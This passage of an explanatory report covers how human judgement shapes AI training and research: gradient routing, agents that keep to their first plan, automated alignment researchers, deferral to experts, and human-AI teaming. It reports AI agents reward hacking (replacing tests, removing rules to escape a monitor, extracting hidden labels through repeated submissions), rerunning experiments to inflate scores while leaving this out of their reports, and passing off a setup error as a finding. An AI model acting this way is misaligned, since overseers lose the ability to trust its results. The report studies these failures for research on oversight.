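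In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed the training updates from 20 words related to virology to a reserved set of neurons. They then deleted those neurons, repaired the model with a little general training and tried to restore the lost knowledge with two examples. Loss remained 0.182 higher on dangerous biology texts and only 0.032 higher on general text. The method was sensitive to its settings, and routing more data did more harm to the knowledge they wanted to keep.

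Later versions reduced this drawback. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. General learning needed about 6% more computation. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model.

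In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare type of code. One training run could then serve users with different permissions. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as never training on its data. When half the labels were missing, a model with the modules removed predicted the restricted material as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained without the labelled data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

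The same technique may help with reward hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, for which it returned both a solution and the code that tested it. The model could cheat by replacing the test, which a monitor always caught, or in other ways that the monitor always missed. Penalising the detected cheating eliminated it, but the model then removed a rule from the test on about 26% of attempts. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had the same problem.

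With routing, the monitor decided only which neurons an attempt could update. It did not change the reward, so the model gained nothing by escaping detection. During training, the model still replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the reserved neurons, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before this training. When they deleted the same neurons without having used routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

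Ward and colleagues also trained the remaining network on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat, so the method needs some tasks with a reliable reward. Their largest test, on a 32-billion-parameter model, used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

Roland and colleagues warn that routing may be unable to cleanly separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. For example, much of the biology behind vaccines is also useful for making weapons. The researchers also don't know whether ordinary post-training would strengthen or erode the boundaries between modules.

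## Human decisions about the course of a run

Developers choose an architecture, or reserve neurons for a topic, before training begins. During a run, they can change the learning rate, swap the data, return to an earlier checkpoint or abandon the method. These decisions take a person very little time, and AI agents now make many of them.

### Adjusting a run while it is going

*Interactive Training* presents software that adds a control panel to a live training run. The panel plots the loss and the size of the gradient. The user can set a new learning rate, limit the gradient's size, change the training data, reset damaged weights or go back to a saved checkpoint. A new learning rate takes effect after the current gradient step. If the user goes back to a checkpoint, the software can keep the old continuation as a separate branch, so the user can compare two choices from the same starting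 point.

The straight-line example from the start of the report shows why people need to watch the learning rate. Each update multiplies the prediction's error by 1 − 20η, where η is the learning rate. At 0.01, the error shrinks by a fifth per step. At 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, so the prediction swings between too low and too high but still settles. At 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and the loss climbs from 9 to 12.96 and then 18.66. Anyone looking at the loss curve can see that something is wrong. Halving the rate to 0.055 gives a multiplier of −0.1, which cuts the loss to a hundredth of its previous value at every step. A large network has no such simple formula, so people have to judge the learning rate from the curves.

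In the software's first test, an expert fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text. The comparison run started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and lowered it linearly to zero. The expert saw the training loss swinging, reduced the rate, and ended with a lower validation loss than the comparison run. The test compared the expert with only one fixed schedule on one small model, so trying several schedules in advance might have worked just as well.

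A language model also made this kind of correction. The researchers set the learning rate 500 times higher, at 0.005, with no schedule to lower it. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini received a text summary of the recent losses and could double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. It lowered the rate in time to rescue the run. Nine halvings undo a 500-fold error, so the task required little judgement.

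Without such tools, people usually stop the job, change the settings and start again. *Interactive Training* cites OPT, a large language model that Meta trained in 2022, which needed at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. Its developers also picked checkpoints by hand to recover when the loss diverged. Agents can now do much of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents complete, without help, 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involve launching one.

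### Agents that keep to their first plan

It is harder to decide whether the whole approach is wrong. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents make this decision when they post-train a model on their own. They distinguish strategy (the training algorithm, data source and training stages) from execution (everything else, such as the learning rate, data format and bugs).

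Suppose the best strategy for a benchmark could score 80, the agent's first strategy could score at most 60, and the agent finishes at 50. It has lost 20 points to strategy and 10 to execution. Tuning its settings can recover only the 10 points lost to execution.

The runs came from PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent gets a pretrained model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that the best agent at the time used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 23.2%. That was about three times the untouched models' average of 7.5%, but less than half the 51.1% that human teams achieved with the same models at their own laboratories. Those teams presumably had far more than ten hours.

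Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 of these runs, 900 of which reached training. They compared 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments and found a change of strategy in only 74 (2.1%). The algorithm changed in 35 pairs, the data source in 38 and the stages in one. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the records showed the data source for only 1,401 pairs. If the agents changed data sources equally often in the rest, the rate would be just under 4%.

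The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. In runs where the researchers could identify that strategy, Anthropic's Claude Code began by fine-tuning all of the model's weights 72% of the time, while OpenAI's Codex CLI began by training a small add-on 90% of the time. The two agents differed in the same direction on all 28 combinations of benchmark and model. They seldom changed strategy after failing. On the 2025 AIME, where scores stayed close to zero, even the agent that switched most often did so in only 10.6% of pairs.

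To find out what the agents lacked, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of advice from open-source training projects, and a second agent that analysed checkpoints and made suggestions. They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and the 2025 AIME. On its own, the agent closed 48.6% of the gap between the pretrained model and its developer's official post-trained version, and with these additions it closed 75.1%.

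The improvement came from execution. The researchers tracked the second agent's advice in one run per benchmark. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In the programming run, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reports. The main agent wrote the scripts for it but never ran them, and trained 14 variants of the same fine-tuning.

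The count of 21 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the second agent repeated it. One recommendation in one run accounts for 11 of the 21. Even so, ignoring that advice 11 times when the scores had stopped improving is a clear failure to act on evidence.

More computation didn't fix this either. On the AIME, using about 14 million additional tokens yielded one more solved problem, which could easily be chance.

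### When a person steps in

Lim and colleagues then let a person decide the strategy. In the first test, a reviewer had to approve the agent's plan before training began. For the AIME, the agent proposed fine-tuning on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer told it to use fine-tuning only as a short warm-up and to spend most of the run on reinforcement learning. The agent accepted this, then found that the model could already write answers in the required format and dropped the warm-up without being told to. This showed that the agent could carry out a strategy it had not proposed.

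But the agent then stuck to the new strategy as firmly as it had to its own. The runs reached their best scores within the first few rounds of training. After that, the agent kept adjusting settings and repeating attempts that its journal already listed as failures.

In the second test, the person intervened partway through a run. For each benchmark, the researchers forked a finished run, which means they restarted it from an intermediate checkpoint with one new instruction. The new branch had the same hardware and no more time than the original had left, so the comparison isolates the effect of the instruction much better than comparing two separate runs would. One branch was told to switch to a named alternative, which in each case included reinforcement learning. Another was told only to reconsider its strategy.

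| What happened after the checkpoint | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent continued on its own | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| A person told it to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| A person named a different strategy | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The middle row is less exact than the others because its GSM8K score comes from 150 problems instead of the full test, and its AIME score uses one attempt per problem instead of eight.

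A single instruction to switch from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning raised scores by 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The two AIME problems are too few to support a conclusion. When the instruction was only to reconsider, the agent kept fine-tuning in all three cases, so a reminder that other options existed was not enough, and the person had to choose one. The earlier fine-tuning probably helped by giving reinforcement learning usable answers to start from, as pretraining did for R1-Zero.

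The size of the gains is uncertain because the experiment used one small base model and one forked run per benchmark. The researchers also chose the checkpoint and the alternative after seeing how the original run ended, which someone supervising a live run could not do.

The GSM8K run was also poor. It finished at 47.76%, while three other runs with the same tools and no human guidance averaged 77.3%. The instruction raised it to 65.2%, still below that average. On HumanEval, the guided branch only matched the 62.8% average of the other unguided runs. These results show that a person can improve a run that has gone badly, but the same instruction might add much less to a typical run.

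Switching algorithms can improve an agent's results or make them worse. Among the few agents that switched without being told to, one roughly doubled its win rate on a writing benchmark, from about 8% to 16.7%. Another agent's score on a writing test fell from 0.539 to 0.478 after the same switch.

### Nine researchers with different starting points

People can also shape a project by deciding where each agent begins. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of agents an open research question: how can developers train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it? The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

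(student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. With a weak teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the method recovers half of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much better an agent is than a researcher, because the comparison favours the agents in some ways. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They could also invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones, and they could submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring.

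In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, it suggested that one agent use tools for studying a model's internal activity and that another try reweighting the data. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score.

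Wen and colleagues measured this crowding with entropy, the average information in bits needed to identify which approach an agent is using. Nine agents on nine different approaches have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If six of them move to the same approach and the other three stay on separate ones, the entropy falls to 1.45 bits. The assigned directions kept the entropy from collapsing. They may also have made up for the habit that Lim and colleagues found. If agents tend to stay with their first plan, starting them in different directions covers several plans even if no agent switches.

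More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. The team tried a fixed workflow in which each agent had to propose ideas, write a plan and code, run a small test, run the full training and analyse the results. Agents with no set workflow did better, because they could use a little computing time to test the assumption behind an idea before running a full experiment. A list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to much worse results. Many of these ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and committing to them early wasted computing time.

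The team compared workflows and idea lists only in development runs, not at full scale. The results fit the earlier evidence from games, since a fixed workflow is a rule of thumb rather than an exact fact.

### Why human work moves towards evaluation

The agents also hacked the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and used that answer. In the programming task, an agent was supposed to train a model to judge whether code was correct, but it ran the code against tests and used the results instead. Agents also extracted hidden labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the whole set, and checking whether the score went up, which meant the new label was correct.

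The team disqualified these entries and patched the environment, but the agents found new hacks. A limit on submissions stopped the hacking only when it allowed just around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

An honest method can also fail to transfer to other tasks or to production training. The best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, still twice the human baseline for programming. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the programming results worse. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the model's own preferences was too simple. They tried only one method at this scale, so the result doesn't rule out the others.

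These problems explain why Wen and colleagues expect human work to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. An hour of an agent's work cost about $22, so a team can afford to test many ideas. But, as in best-of-n selection, choosing the idea with the highest score favors ideas that benefited from luck or from flaws in the test. If random variation moves scores by about one point, the best of 100 attempts with a useless method will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

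When a project already has hundreds of ideas, a person adds little by contributing another, but removing a shortcut from the test improves the selection among all of them. In this project, people chose the problem and the score, balanced the programming data so that difficulty didn't reveal the answer, and set aside two datasets to check whether the methods worked elsewhere. They also read the winning methods. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying these methods took far less time than inventing them would have, but expect agents to produce ideas that are much harder to check.

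The agents' problem was unusually suitable because a program could score their results with a single number. Anthropic chose it for that reason and says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Before agents could do similar work on those, someone would have to solve the research problem of finding a measure that captures what people want and still does so after thousands of attempts to raise the score.

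### Epoch AI's tests of research and ordinary work

In other tests, an agent has to decide for itself whether its research has succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results when the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on this method, and each received 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

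Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When the researchers adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Their transcripts show that they understood what this would do. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Someone therefore had to check each result by hand, which used up some of the time that an automated researcher saves.

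Newer models did better, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method without disclosing it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. This was the opposite of the mistake in the post-training runs. A supervisor who knew the method would have told Fable 5.1 to keep going, just as Lim and colleagues told their agent to stop. The test covers only one human discovery, so it is weak evidence of how often either mistake occurs.

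In October, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own everyday work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

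A human supervisor might catch setup errors that a model reports as findings. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who opened a few of the empty results would probably have found the faulty setting within minutes.

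The November round used newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests they would be unreliable as the only judges of an automated project.

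Someone still has to find and fix the remaining faults in work that scores 82%, so the score does not mean that 82% of the job is gone. But once a model meets the whole standard, the human work can disappear quickly. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

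### Guiding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, human guidance may be useful mainly at the beginning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

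Claude could safely move ahead of its guide because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Neither Alpöge nor anyone else had to follow each line to know that the argument was correct. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the first version had 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Epoch AI's researchers had no such check for the claims in Sol's and Fable 5's reports, so they had to keep reading closely until the end.

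Alpöge's account documents a human contribution to the choice of approach but does not measure how much that contribution mattered. Nobody has reported an unguided run from the same starting point. Claude might have found the approach alone, or it might have spent the whole effort on one that could never work. Forking the project at the points where Alpöge intervened could help settle this.

### How quickly the human share may shrink

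Agents are already taking over routine corrections, and they are starting to take over longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the rate on the shorter tasks rose another 23 points over the next seven months, it would reach 69% by May 2027. Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, so the agents' abilities may have grown more slowly than these figures suggest.

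OpenAI's main ideas still came mostly from people, but this is changing too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

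Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, for both models. These are recollections from a small group, and people may overrate their own part. One of the researchers interviewed also had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last long.

Anthropic gives a much lower figure for its own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company said in June that people made a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's account, because a count of decisions treats small and large choices equally. If agents make 95 decisions about settings and a person makes five about strategy, the human share is 5%, but those five may determine most of the result.

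Agents may also be getting better at strategy. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* relies mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, because newer models gave unstable results or trained on the test data. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares models in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small changes to a known method, such as shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable introduced new ideas, but it was also the most prone to exploit the rules. People may therefore have to spend more time checking ideas even if they no longer need to supply them.

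Ramez Naam expects the change to take longer than many forecasts imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than the benchmarks behind those forecasts. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The 80% success rate matters for supervision because someone still has to check all the work of an agent that succeeds half the time. Human ideas could therefore become a small part of AI research within a year or two, while people keep checking the agents' work for longer.

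## How to find the points where human judgement changes the result

Experts have limited time to divide between reviewing an agent's plans, writing tests and reading finished answers. To divide it well, a project needs an estimate of how much each kind of judgement improves the result.

### What a judgement is worth

The value of information is the expected result with a judgement, minus the expected result without it, minus the cost of the judgement. The expected result is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

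Suppose a training run will score 65 if it continues. Switching to another method would score 80 with probability 0.4 and 50 otherwise, for an average of 62. Without advice, the team should therefore continue. An adviser who always knew whether the switch would work would recommend it 40% of the time, and the average score would be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 65 = 71. Perfect advice would therefore add 6 points to the average score, before costs.

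Real reviewers sometimes recommend a switch that fails or advise against one that would have worked.

| Reviewer is right | Switches that work | Switches that fail | Continues | Average score | Worth of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 40% | 0% | 60% | 71 | 6 |
| 80% of the time | 32% | 12% | 56% | 68 | 3 |
| 60% of the time | 24% | 24% | 52% | 65 | 0 |

The last reviewer, who is right 60% of the time, is more accurate than a coin flip but doesn't improve the average score. When that reviewer recommends switching, the team is equally likely to score 80 or 50 if it switches, which averages to the same 65 it would get by continuing. Following a reviewer who is right with probability q changes the score by 15 × (q − 0.6) on average. If the review also delays the run and this lowers the score by 1 point, following the 80% reviewer raises the average score by 2 points.

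Expert advice has no value when it can't change the decision, however important the decision is. If continuing scored only 45, the team would do better to switch even if the switch went badly, so even perfect advice would be worth nothing.

### When extra advice makes a decision worse

In theory, free advice can never hurt, because the person who receives it can ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of an AI's information A to a person who already has information H as

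v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where v is the most that a decision-maker could gain from the information in brackets. This is never negative. Actual decisions can still get worse, because people often treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence.

In the training example, suppose a small benchmark favours switching, and such benchmarks are right 58% of the time. This raises the chance that switching will work from 40% to 48%. The expected score from switching is now 64.4, so the team should still continue. But an AI adviser that has read the same benchmark also recommends switching. If the team counts its recommendation as separate evidence, it will put the chance at 56%, expect a score of 66.8 and switch.

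Amin and colleagues find that the harm depends on how much the two sources overlap. With little overlap, even weak AI advice helps. With moderate overlap, weak advice hurts and strong advice helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone as the AI improves. Their model also implies that the AI deciding alone eventually becomes the best arrangement in every case if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

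*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the information value available in a task, while people's own decisions carried about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still carried only about 30%, so they missed most of what the AI could have contributed.

### Learning to defer

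A team can avoid mixing two opinions by deciding who handles each case. In learning to defer, a system learns both to answer and to recognise when it should hand a case to a person. If all mistakes cost the same, it should hand over a case when

P(the person is right) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right).

If the person's time has a price, the gap between the two probabilities must be large enough to cover it.

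*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a common way to train a system to hand cases over to a person. A model that chooses among ten labels gets an eleventh output, which means "ask the person". Each update raises the output for the correct label, and raises the eleventh output too if the person got that example right. The system hands over a case when the eleventh output is the highest.

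Suppose a model and a person face 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones.

| Who answers | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 60% | 88 |
| Person | 85% | 75% | 83 |
| Model on easy cases, person on hard ones | 95% | 75% | 91 |

The person is less accurate than the model overall but adds three correct answers. That gain depends on a good estimate of the person's accuracy. If the estimate is 97%, the system hands every case to the person and gets 83 right. If the estimate is 55%, it hands over none and gets 88 right. If the person tires and falls to 50% on the hard cases while the estimate stays at 75%, the total is 86, which is worse than the model alone.

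People's accuracy can fall as they tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real people labelling small pictures. A system that assumed constant accuracy scored between 0.9 and 3.5 percentage points lower than the better of two systems that allowed for change. Most of the improvement came from learning when each person's accuracy usually fell.

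A system that tracks the person's results can also miss changes in their performance, because it gets results only for the cases it hands over. If it stops handing over cases when the person is tired, it can't detect that they have recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check.

Some mistakes in deciding when to hand a case to a person are unavoidable. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the system must be able to identify where each party is better, which may be impossible if the person relies on information the system doesn't have. For example, suppose a doctor has met half the patients in a group whose scans look alike to the system. She is right 95% of the time on those patients and 55% on the others, while the model is right 80% of the time on both halves. Her average is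 75%, so the system never sends her any of these cases. If it had a record of which patients she had met, it could send her those, and the pair would be right 87.5% of the time. Letting the doctor claim cases herself would recover some of the lost accuracy, provided she knows when her information is useful.

### A test on checking facts

People can use the same method to choose which of a model's outputs they should check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of its valid judgements that matched its most common verdict on that sentence.

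The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People therefore improved the result by judging about 15% of the sentences, although they were less accurate than the AI on the full set. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from among those that performed best on the same data, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

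Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence led them to follow it when it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% with the search results and evidence, though some of those raters had taken part before and may have improved with practice.

In a later round, individual raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

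Developers can also split the judgements that train a reward model between people and a language model. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router that sends each comparison to one or the other, and reported that this produced better labels.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 marks.

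People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

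Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so the results are weak evidence about systems that divide the cases in advance. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, which is too few to support a conclusion.

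Stronger models have not yet changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But they did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). This second comparison covers only 54 experiments because most studies didn't test the AI alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026.

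Studies that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both measures. These studies may have differed in other ways too, so the results don't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but they are a reason to test it in controlled experiments.

People may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two alone when people got both the AI's explanations and feedback on the outcome, but tended to do worse when people got explanations without feedback. A reviewer of training runs who never learns how the rejected option would have turned out lacks similar feedback.

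### When to step in

A reviewer also has to choose when to intervene. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to watch a simulated student (a small language model) reason through brain teasers. Half saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. The other half read all the reasoning before deciding whether and where they would have interrupted. The researchers gave four larger language models the same task, but when they showed the models the full reasoning, they also told them whether the student's final answer was right.

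| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted while reading along | 74% of cases | 94% of cases |
| Average point of interruption | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Interrupted after seeing everything | 79% of cases | 71% of cases |
| Average point chosen afterwards | 63% of the way through | 57% of the way through |

People waited for evidence that the student was going wrong, while the models often interrupted before there was any. On puzzles that the student would have solved alone, the models interrupted 72% of the time while reading along but never after seeing everything. People interrupted about 40% of the time in both cases, sometimes just to praise the student.

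The researchers measured the effect of the models' interruptions on 1,500 problems, which also covered mathematics and code. The net gain per interruption was 0.20 correct answers when the models read along and 0.30 when they had seen everything. Per 100 problems, the models interrupted 90 times when they read along, for about 18 extra correct answers, and 54 times when they had seen everything, for about 16. Reading along therefore gained slightly more in total but took 36 more interruptions, which matters most when each one takes an expert's time.

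The study does not show that people's later interventions led to better answers, because it reports no such scores for the human teachers. The models' help did not reliably improve the student's results on new problems of the same kind. The student's weights did not change, so these results concern help during one attempt, not training.

The value-of-information formula shows why advice is worth more partway through a training run than very early or very late. Suppose the reviewer's accuracy rises steadily from 60% at the start to 100% at the end, while the possible gain or loss from switching shrinks in proportion to the time left. A review is then worth nothing at the start, 1.1 points a quarter of the way through, 1.5 points at the halfway mark and nothing at the end.

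### Five tests for a point of intervention

A designer rarely knows these probabilities in advance but can measure whether a human input works. The tests below start with the cheapest.

| Question | Measurement | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person judge better than the available automatic check? | Accuracy of both on the same cases, against trusted answers | Use the check, and keep people for cases where it is weak |
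| Does the input change the result when two runs start from the same state? | Difference in score between branches with and without the input, over several repeats | Spend the hours elsewhere |
| Does the effect survive later training? | The same difference before and after the remaining stages | Give the input later, or repeat it |
| Does it appear on held-out evaluations? | The same difference on cases kept out of training and tuning | Make the input more varied |
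| Does further optimisation work against it? | Training score and independent human ratings at successive checkpoints | Repair the reward, or stop earlier |

The comparison with an automatic check should include price. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared ways of labelling TikTok comments to train hate speech detectors. People labelled 530 comments, chosen by active learning, for $44. A language model labelled 25,000 for $29, and three of the four detectors did better when trained on its labels. The fourth did about equally well with either set, and did best with a full set of human labels, which cost $316. People may therefore be more useful checking a sample of the model's labels than producing new ones.

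The designer should compare accuracy on separate groups of cases as well as overall, since Google DeepMind's raters were useful only where the AI was unsure. For some questions, such as which of two tones users prefer, people's choice is itself the correct answer, and a check can only predict that choice.

Running branches from the same checkpoint, with and without a human input, isolates the effect of that input, as in the forked runs where a person told an agent to change its method. Natarajan and colleagues argue that such ablations, which remove one component and measure what changes, are essential when a person is in control of the system. One pair of runs is seldom enough. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a 4-point gain could easily be chance. Averaging the differences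 from four pairs reduces that standard deviation to about 2.1 points.

Researchers should also measure an effect again at the end of training, because later stages can remove it. Reasoning training may have removed the effect of OpenAI's midtraining documents in this way. If an input adds 12 points at first and 3 at the end, a quarter of its effect remains. The human ratings used in the last test must not feed back into training, or the learner will start to optimise them too.

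### Dividing 100 expert hours

Imagine a charity that trains a model to draft replies to tenants' questions about repairs, rent and eviction. An automatic check compares each draft's legal references and deadlines with a database. The charity's housing lawyers can give 100 hours. The team spends 20 of them on the five tests, then divides the other 80 among writing examples, labelling answers, writing tests, reviewing the training run halfway through and auditing the final model.

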